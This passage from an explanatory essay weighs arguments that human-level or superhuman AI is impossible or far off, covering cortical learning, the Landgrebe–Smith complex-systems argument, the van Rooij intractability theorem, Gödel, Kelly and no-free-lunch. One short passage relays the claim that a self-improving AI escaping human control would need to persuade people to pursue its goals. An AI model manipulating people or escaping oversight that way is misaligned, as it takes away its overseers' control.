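Randall O'Reilly of the University of California, Davis thinks the problem is already solved. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he proposes that a cortical network first represents a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, what happened. A synapse strengthens if activity rises between the two moments and weakens if it falls, and he shows that this approximates backpropagation. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Jang and colleagues on neurons in a dish. Activity that rose from 25 to 50 spikes a second strengthened the synapses, and activity that fell from 50 to 25 weakened them. Steady activity at 50 changed nothing, although under the popular rule that "cells that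 fire together wire together" it should have strengthened them most.

O'Reilly's account separates the prediction from the correction in time, which Francioni and colleagues call biologically implausible. Their account places ordinary signals and teaching signals in different parts of the neuron, but O'Reilly doubts that the densely interconnected cortex keeps such channels apart. If O'Reilly is right, the cortex learns by roughly the method that already trains language models, so the advances still needed for human-level AI lie elsewhere. If he is wrong, Byrnes could be right that the brain's main learning method is still undiscovered.

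### Chess, Go and conversation

Another version of the argument relies on the history of AI instead of neuroscience. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. *The New York Times* then suggested that victory at Go would be the real sign of intelligence, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol without being able to play anything else. GPT-4.5 later passed for human in Turing's test, which is based on conversation.

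If experts have repeatedly misjudged which tasks require general intelligence, AI's success at the next task thought to require it may not mean general intelligence is near. Defenders of AI see the same history as unfair to machines. Musser writes that after each advance the field redrew the boundary between humans and machines to keep the two apart.

Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go, so their victories were poor evidence of progress towards generality. Outside the contest it won, GPT-4.5 could write programs, translate and explain tax law, and Chen and colleagues would say that such systems have general intelligence. The pattern from chess and Go therefore applies only weakly to language models. But a very capable system can lack something that is hard to specify. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra speeds up his work but has no creative spark, and nobody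 knows how many engineering steps it would take to add one.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic objection to counting early successes as progress. In the 1960s and 1970s he compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and believes this is progress towards the moon. He later used the name "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that the first success and the final goal lie on one continuous path. Dreyfus also argued that human skill depends on a body and on practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules. This second argument applied to the rule-based programs of his day and is less of a problem for networks that learn from examples. The first-step objection applies to any method, but it doesn't prove that a particular method will fail. Some first steps do lead to the goal, and people often find out which only afterwards.

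The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated this criticism in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One is the fallacy Dreyfus identified. Another is the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines, although algebra is often easier for programs than clearing a table. A third is the use of "wishful mnemonics", Drew McDermott's phrase for names that overstate what they describe. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", people can mistake a high score for comprehension even when the program has found a shortcut. The last is the belief that intelligence happens only in the brain, although thinking may depend on having a body.

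The argument about the second fallacy has held up well, as GPT-5's uneven scores illustrate. The argument about bodies looks weaker. Language models have come much further without bodies than it suggests, although this doesn't show that they can reach human-level intelligence without them.

### What LeCun, Marcus and Sutton would add

The best-known critics of language models do name specific things the models lack. Yann LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs and build "world models", which predict what will happen in their surroundings. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he calls language models a dead end, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for his alternative in June.

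LeCun set out his reasons in Seoul in October 2026. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), relaying a *Korea Herald* report, says he accepts that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Most information about the physical world is much less predictable. He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

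His proposed solution, the joint embedding predictive architecture, learns a compressed description of a scene and predicts only how that description will change, because a system cannot forecast the movement of every leaf on a tree in the wind. To plan, it predicts the results of several actions and picks the one that should bring it closest to its goal. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots controlled by the model could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a real success, but a long way from driving a car, let alone doing a physicist's job. The comparison with a teenager is also less clear than it sounds, because the teenager has spent sixteen years watching the world before the first driving lesson.

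Gary Marcus, who dismissed Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI in September 2026, also says that language models lack proper models of the world. In 2025 he pointed out that language models trained on the rules of chess and countless games still made illegal moves. In *The New York Times* in September 2025, he recommended giving AI explicit world models, some built-in knowledge of concepts such as space, time and causality, and "neurosymbolic" designs, which combine neural networks with programs that follow logical rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which has such a design, a language model suggests an extra line or point in a diagram, and a logic program works out everything that follows. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

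Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot form any model of a world. Marcus could reply that the worlds in that test are small. If a language model that runs programs and logical tools counts as neurosymbolic, then AI companies are already building something close to what he recommends.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what happens when it acts. He argued that because the models have no goal in the world, they cannot find out during use whether they did the right thing. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get researchers "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

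Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent sets itself small tasks, learns ways to carry them out, learns how each way changes its situation, and uses what it has learned to plan. It does all this continually during use. The design depends on neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely, but in 2024 Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* that standard ones gradually lose the ability to learn. They prevented this in their tests by regularly resetting a few little-used units. Nobody has yet built a full OaK agent that comes near human ability.

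These three critics each have a short list of what is missing, so none of them holds the ignorance argument in its strongest form. Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published a 12-step plan in 2022. But the lists conflict. Marcus wants to build in knowledge about the world, while Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that this approach has repeatedly lost to general methods that use more computing power. Sutton puts learning from reward at the centre, while LeCun has compared it to the cherry on a cake. This disagreement among experts with long records about what kind of thing is missing is better evidence for the ignorance argument than any one of their lists.

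### Flying without a theory of flight

The main reply is that engineers often succeed without a full theory. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 after measuring the lift of about 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. Mathematicians were only beginning to work out the theory of lift, and Ludwig Prandtl's account of finite wings came in 1918. The Wrights also didn't need to understand how a bird's brain controls its feathers. Language models are an even closer example, because their developers had no theory of grammar or common sense to work from.

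This refutes the claim that people must understand the brain before they can match it, but it does not show that anyone can tell how many steps remain. The Wrights knew how much weight the wings had to lift and how much thrust the engine needed to overcome the drag, so they could measure how far short they were. AI developers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall with more computing power, but nobody knows what level of error corresponds to human-level intelligence, or whether any does.

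Even the Wrights misjudged how close flight was. Wilbur later admitted telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Simon made the opposite mistake in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Ignorance about cognition is no better as evidence that human-level AI is far away. Someone who says that nobody understands cognition well enough to count the missing steps cannot also claim that there are many, because there could be one, or even none with enough computing power. To argue that language models are a dead end, LeCun, Marcus and Sutton need evidence of particular things that such models cannot learn, and that evidence weakens whenever a new model learns one of them. Forecasters can also extrapolate from how quickly past gaps closed, without knowing what causes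 the remaining ones, but then they are assuming that the remaining gaps resemble the earlier ones. Anyone who takes this ignorance seriously should spread their estimate over a wide range of dates that includes the next few years.

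## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

A mathematical proof that human-level AI cannot be built would hold however well the next model performed. It would be a stronger argument than our ignorance about the brain, which cannot show that such AI is far away. People have looked for a proof in complex systems theory, the theory of computation and logic.

### Minds as complex systems

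The most sweeping attempt comes from the founder of a German AI company and a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book first published in 2022, claim that no machine will ever have the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. Human-level AI needs technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
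3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

In a "complex" system, in the technical sense used here, the parts keep affecting one another, energy flows in and out, the same event has different effects in different contexts, and even the range of possible states can change. Turbulent water and living things are examples. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, and equations describe it well. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what it will do. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

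Most of the weight rests on the premise that nobody can model a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Rolling one die a million times gives an average close to 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, for almost every starting state,

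$$\frac{f(x_0) + f(x_1) + \cdots + f(x_{n-1})}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; \bar{f} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

- $x_0$ is the starting state, $x_1$ is the state one step later, and so on for $n$ states.
- $f$ is whatever someone measures, such as the number on the die.
- The left side is the average of $f$ along a single history.
- $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$ over all possible states, weighted by their probability.

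Formally, a system is ergodic if it has no separate regions that it can never leave. If it had two such regions, a history that began in one would never enter the other, and its average would depend on where it started.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a coin flip multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads or 0.6 on tails. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, and over a long run heads and tails come up about equally often. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

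Suppose many players start with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents, because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money. The average over all players therefore does not predict what will happen to any one of them.

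Machine learning relies on averages too. A training program looks for a model $h$ with a low average error on past examples,

$$\frac{\ell(h(q_1), a_1) + \cdots + \ell(h(q_m), a_m)}{m},$$

where $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the inputs, $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the right answers and $\ell$ measures how far off the model was each time. Developers use this number to estimate the average error on future cases. The estimate is sound if the future cases come from the same probability distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so that life always brings cases from outside the old distribution. A low error in training then "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

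### Two replies from mathematics and physics

Defenders of AI often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. A neural network with one hidden layer calculates

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b),$$

where $A$, $b$ and $C$ hold the adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any margin of error. Unless $\sigma$ is a polynomial, some network of this form stays within the margin over the whole region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network comes as close to it as anyone could want.

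Landgrebe and Smith answer that training may not find the right numbers even if they exist. They add that the theorem covers only bounded regions, while the world keeps producing new kinds of input, and that it assumes a stable function for the network to approximate. They are right about training, and that alone means the theorem doesn't prove that human-level AI is achievable. Their point about stability is weaker. The right reply to a remark depends on context, but a function can take that context as part of its input, and a fixed rule for learning from everything that has happened so far can produce behaviour that keeps changing indefinitely.

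The other reply comes from physics. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in 1936 that a simple kind of computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. In 1985 David Deutsch extended this idea, proposing that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch's machine is a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems exactly. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

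Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture. They also object that a simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and nobody could measure all this. They argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would be no better at forecasting an open world.

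The principle is unproven, and nobody will ever measure 10²⁶ particles in a living head. But intelligence can't depend on their exact state, because drinking a cup of coffee changes the state of a vast number of them and the drinker can still do algebra. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the whole system has to work, since psychoactive drugs can disrupt the mind. Some changes clearly matter a great deal, but that doesn't mean every detail does.

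The objection about forecasting sets a higher standard for machines than for people, who also live through only one history and can't forecast an open world. An exact simulation of a mathematician couldn't predict next year's news, but it would prove theorems as well as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once somebody knows them. This undermines the comparison with perpetual motion, because the laws of physics forbid a perpetual motion machine no matter how much its builder knows. On their account, the obstacle to simulating a brain is that people can't obtain the model.

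### Learning without a guarantee

An engineer also probably doesn't need a predictive model of the brain. A program could hold a conversation as well as a particular person without predicting what that person would say. Similarly, climate models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2040, but they generate storms that behave much like real ones.

Non-ergodicity by itself also does not prevent learning. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic but the coin is regular. A program that recorded the multipliers for a few dozen rounds would learn the rule and could then calculate that a player should stake only a quarter of their wealth each time. The two multipliers become 1.125 and 0.9, and the typical result changes from a loss of 5% a round to a gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, which may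 have no such regular part. That is fair, but then the case against machines rests mostly on other properties of complex systems rather than on non-ergodicity.

The same point holds more generally, because Solomonoff's limit on the ideal predictor's errors does not require the process to be ergodic. The predictor could still make a great many errors in a very complicated world, and no real computer can run it, but both problems would remain if the world were ergodic.

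The weakest step in the argument is the one from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A doctor who has learned from past patients has no guarantee of success with a new disease, yet usually does far better than someone with no training. Brains, too, have only a finite past to learn from, made up of their owner's experience and the evolutionary history that shaped the genome. Landgrebe and Smith grant that people respond well to non-ergodic processes, even "without any preparation", and define intelligence as this ability. Since they are materialists, they must think that some physical mechanism achieves it. They would have to show that no computer could use a similar mechanism, and the lack of a statistical guarantee doesn't show this, because brains lack one too.

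They make the testable prediction that evaluations with continually renewed data will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. They support this prediction with audits that found leaked or faulty questions in well-known AI tests, though they concede that bad tests don't prove their thesis. The evidence of 2026 is mostly against them. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar worlds on ARC-AGI-3, and AI systems have found proofs that no one had written before. Someone could still object that puzzles and proofs are tidier than ordinary life.

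If the argument held, it would also rule out AI far beyond human intelligence, because no software could be even as intelligent as a crow. Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to the "Singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself beyond human control. They argue that a machine designing its own successor would at first need people's help, so it would have to persuade them to pursue a series of very complex goals. They think only a human-level AI could do that, and that there will never be one.

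### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that a program which behaves like a person could exist, but they claim to prove that finding it by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time or data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, existing or future.

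Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than $K$ bits that does at least slightly better than chance at choosing behaviour a human might choose. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, her program $A$ must satisfy

$$p_A - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that supplies her examples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour.
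- $s$ is a situation, written as a string of $n$ zeros and ones.
- $p_A$ is the probability that, in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the program chooses something a human might do.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a human might show in situation $s$.
- $|B_s|/|B|$ is the chance of picking one of these at random.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the required margin over chance. It and $\delta(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

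The bar is deliberately low. If Dr. Ingenia can't clear it, the reasoning goes, real engineers with messy data have no hope. The proof compares her task with an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each made up of a string of bits $x$ and a single bit $y$, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which. The argument is then:

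1. Creating human-like AI by machine learning means solving AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning efficiently could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.
3. No efficient method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. Therefore nobody can create human-like AI efficiently by machine learning.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including most code-breaking. Nearly all specialists believe that no such method exists, even for computers that make random choices. That belief is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

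The link between the two problems is a reduction, a standard technique that turns a solver for one problem into a solver for another. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone with a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle could give it the examples, with each $x$ labelled as a "situation" and each $y$ as a "behaviour", and set $K$ equal to $k$. The method returns a program, which they can test on fresh examples. If, after enough repetitions, the best program beats chance by a clear margin, the answer is "perfect", because no program that short could do so in a "chance" puzzle. Otherwise the answer is "chance", because the method would very probably have found a good program if there were one. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

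### Which distributions the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the reduction works only if the method can learn from whatever examples the puzzle contains, whereas Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. In the informal statement of her problem, $\mathcal{D}$ means the distribution of human behaviour in different situations, but in the proof it means any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on other distributions of this kind. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, a limit already familiar from Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

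To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning this task is intractable, although neural networks learned it in 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable. Many problems that are hard in general have easy special cases. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions at most two variables.

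Human behaviour is full of structure that a learner can exploit. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. Van Rooij considered it important that the proof uses only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. That restriction can matter. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a learning problem that needs exponentially many examples in general but far fewer if a computer can sample the distribution efficiently. However, as Guerzhoy replies, the restriction still allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function.

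The limit on program size raises another difficulty. Hirahara notes that for the distributions in the hardness proof, it is easy to find some rule that fits by using Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving linear equations, but hard to decide whether a much shorter program could do the same job. A linear rule for $n$-bit situations takes only about $n$ bits to write down, so an engineer allowed a program slightly longer than the description of one situation could easily handle these examples. Real AI models have billions of adjustable numbers. Valiant's results suggest a way around this, because good ciphers, if they exist, produce patterns that no efficient learner can pick up with a program of any size, but that version of the theorem would again be about ciphers rather than people.

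The theorem also fits poorly with what language models do. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems necessarily fail to clear even the low bar set for Dr. Ingenia, and they call them "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests. But a random string of letters is almost never something a person would write, so a model that answers in relevant English does far better than chance. van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI may manage simple situations, but they expect it to fail as situations grow more complex. No finite test can refute a claim about what happens as $n$ grows without limit. For the same reason, the claim doesn't specify the size at which failure begins. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, suggests that this limit has not prevented much so far. It describes a world in which AI delivers most of the benefits that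 people once expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken.

Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether machines can learn human behaviour, not that they can. A better proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, or perhaps just a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result from the messages alone. But hardly anyone would conclude that a machine lacks human intelligence because it couldn't predict the result, since another person couldn't either.

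A better proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learner that make it favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn from them easily because they are built to detect the same local patterns in every part of a picture. Children are presumably born with biases that suit human life, and they learn to behave like humans from a limited sample of human behaviour. Engineers may not find equally good biases, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they can't.

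Even if a corrected version of the theorem held, it would mainly bear on how close AI is to human-level intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, so they set no limit on what such a machine could do. The theorem is also about learning to act like people from examples of their behavior. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself rather than by imitating people, so a machine might become more capable than humans without solving Dr. Ingenia's problem.

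Evolution didn't solve the problem of copying humans either, because there were no humans to copy. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution against the broader claim that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. If that claim were true and P ≠ NP, the appearance of people on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. The most natural choice seems to be to keep P ≠ NP and reject the claim about language.

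### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments would rule out human-level AI however much time and data its builders had. It relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no consistent set of mathematical rules can prove all the truths of arithmetic. Let $F$ be such a set of rules, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and precise enough for a computer to check every proof. Gödel showed how to write a statement $G$ about whole numbers that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this statement". If $F$ proved $G$, then $F$ could also prove that this proof exists, which would disprove $G$, and $F$ would contradict itself. So if $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, which makes $G$ true.

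The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) includes it in a case against the theory that the mind is a computer. In outline:

1. Suppose that a computer program could produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can come to know.
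2. These truths would then be the theorems of some set of rules $F$.
3. If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel statement $G$.
4. The mathematician can see that $G$ is true.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that the program can't produce, so there is no such program.

The doubtful step is the claim that the mathematician can see that $G$ is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician has to know that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ would describe everything a human can establish in mathematics, and might be billions of lines long. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that nobody could be expected to see that such a complicated system is free of contradictions.

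Human mathematical reasoning may not be free of contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction. If human mathematical reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem places no limit on a program that copies it, mistakes included. Lucas replied that people are not inconsistent in the way a faulty set of rules is. Ordinary logic lets one derive anything from a contradiction, whereas people who discover one go back and correct something. But a program can also hold beliefs provisionally, notice a conflict and drop one of them. Turing had already said in 1947 that if a machine must be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

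People also seem to have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

Penrose's conclusion is more careful than the popular version. *Paradigms for computation* quotes his inference that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". The word "knowably" leaves open that mathematicians follow a procedure that sometimes goes wrong, or a sound one that they could never recognise as sound. Paul Benacerraf similarly suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Either possibility would allow human-level AI, because developers who train neural networks don't have to write down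 the procedure that the network ends up following or prove that it never errs.

Penrose considers these possibilities implausible and concludes that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably connected with quantum gravity. He therefore rejects the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, whereas Landgrebe and Smith mainly object that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements it assumes. No known law of physics has been shown to produce the kind of process Penrose proposes, and most neuroscientists doubt that delicate quantum states last long enough in warm brain tissue to affect thought.

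If the argument succeeded, people could recognise some mathematical truths that no digital computer program could reach. It is unclear how much this limit would matter. A computer might still be far better than any human at medicine, engineering and nearly all of mathematics, and so count as superintelligent. The limit also would not apply to every possible machine. If brains are physical objects that use some uncomputable process, engineers who understood the process could try to build a device that uses it too.

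## The case that no machine could be far more intelligent than humans

A machine might reach human-level intelligence and then have almost no room to improve. Kevin Kelly, Erik Hoel, François Chollet and David Deutsch have argued for some version of this claim. Their arguments concern the nature of intelligence, so if they are correct, more computing power would not remove the limit.

### Intelligence without a ladder

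Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks the idea of superintelligence rests on a misleading picture. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) draws intelligence as a single line from small animals up to geniuses, which readers can easily imagine continuing past humans. Kelly (2017) compares this picture to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung. Every living species is the product of some three billion years of successful reproduction, so in that sense bacteria are as highly evolved as people.

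Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects future machines to be "extra-human", thinking in unfamiliar ways without ranking above us.

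*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, which are separate skills. Yet every professional centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them, and therefore much better at the job.

The same point holds for any list of abilities. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on ability $i$. Then $A$ is ahead of $B$ without qualification if

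$$a_i > b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Suppose a person scores 6, 4 and 5 on three abilities. A machine that scores 9, 2 and 8 is neither above nor below the person, and Kelly is right about such cases. But a machine that scores 9, 7 and 8 is higher on all three, so it is above the person whichever ability matters most. Because this comparison uses no weights, it also avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that an overall score depends on how the abilities are weighted.

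A commenter on the Princeton post objects that people know which skills playing centre field requires, but not which skills intelligence requires. This is a fair reason to be cautious about calling a particular machine superintelligent, since it might lack an ability nobody had thought to list, but it doesn't show that no machine could have all the abilities.

Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite, since temperature, speed, space and time all are, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But the limit could be far above the human level. The speed of light limits all motion, and it is more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Kelly says that calculators and search engines already surpass people at arithmetic and memory, so humans aren't at the maximum on those dimensions. He would need a reason to think they are at the maximum on the others.

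He also asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI's intelligence grows exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so AI reaches new levels at a steady pace. If so, progress may be less explosive than many people expect, but the growing requirements don't by themselves show where it would stop.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

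Kelly adds that a mind, like any other machine, involves trade-offs, so a system that does everything can't match specialists at each task. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, supports this idea with a theorem in an essay of 2017, which he later updated on The Intrinsic Perspective. David Wolpert and William Macready had published the theorem in 1997. It is about search methods, which look through a set of options for good ones:

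$$\sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

- $f$ is a problem. It assigns a value to every option, and there are finitely many options and possible values.
- $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two search methods. A method uses the values it has seen so far to choose which option to examine next, and never examines the same one twice.
- $m$ is the number of options a method examines.
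- $d_m$ is the list of values it finds, in order.
- $P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1)$ is the probability that method $a_1$ finds exactly this list on problem $f$.
- $\sum_f$ adds the results over every possible problem and counts each one equally.

The two sides are equal for every list, so any measure of success that depends only on the values found has the same average for both methods.

For example, a forager might have time to search only two of three plots, A, B and C, which lie in a row. Each plot has mushrooms (1) or none (0), so there are eight possible problems. The forager always begins with A. Under the "stay close" method, the forager goes next door to B if A has mushrooms and on to C if it doesn't. Under the "move away" method, the forager does the opposite.

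| Plots A, B, C | Successes with "stay close" | Successes with "move away" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both methods average one success per problem. Each also finds "0, 0" in two of the problems, "0, 1" in two, "1, 0" in two and "1, 1" in two, as the theorem requires.

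But real mushrooms tend to grow in patches. Suppose that 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur, because the ground doesn't change twice over so short a distance, and that the other six cases are equally likely. "Stay close" now averages 7/6, or about 1.17 successes, and "move away" averages 5/6, or about 0.83. "Stay close" does 40% better because it exploits a pattern in the world.

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all possible problems have no pattern. For example, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots, and nearly all of them look like static. Doing badly on static doesn't make a program that recognises faces any less useful. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a lizard or a random choice. If the theorem ruled out minds far above the human level, it would also rule out human minds being far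 above a lizard's.

Hoel accepts that the theorem covers every possibility without weighting each by its likelihood, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks also applies to evolution and engineering. A superorganism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now would have to withstand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says that people can define such a creature but that it could not exist. He thinks superintelligence is also impossible, because no single brain or network could do all of the following: play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination.

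Unlike the superorganism, which has to beat every specialist in the specialist's own habitat, a superintelligence only has to be far better than people. It could lose to a dedicated chess program and still run that program whenever it needed a good move. A reader commenting below Hoel's essay makes the related point that there may be a boundary at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far from it. Car designers, for example, often have to choose between power and fuel economy for a given engine, yet a typical modern car is faster than a Ford Model T and uses less fuel.

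As evidence, Hoel noted in 2017 that networks trained on one task did badly at others, and that no game-playing program in one comparison did well at all the games. He has since added that individual systems now perform well on many tasks and that he expects AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime, but he still believes true superintelligence is impossible.

### Culture, tools and brains

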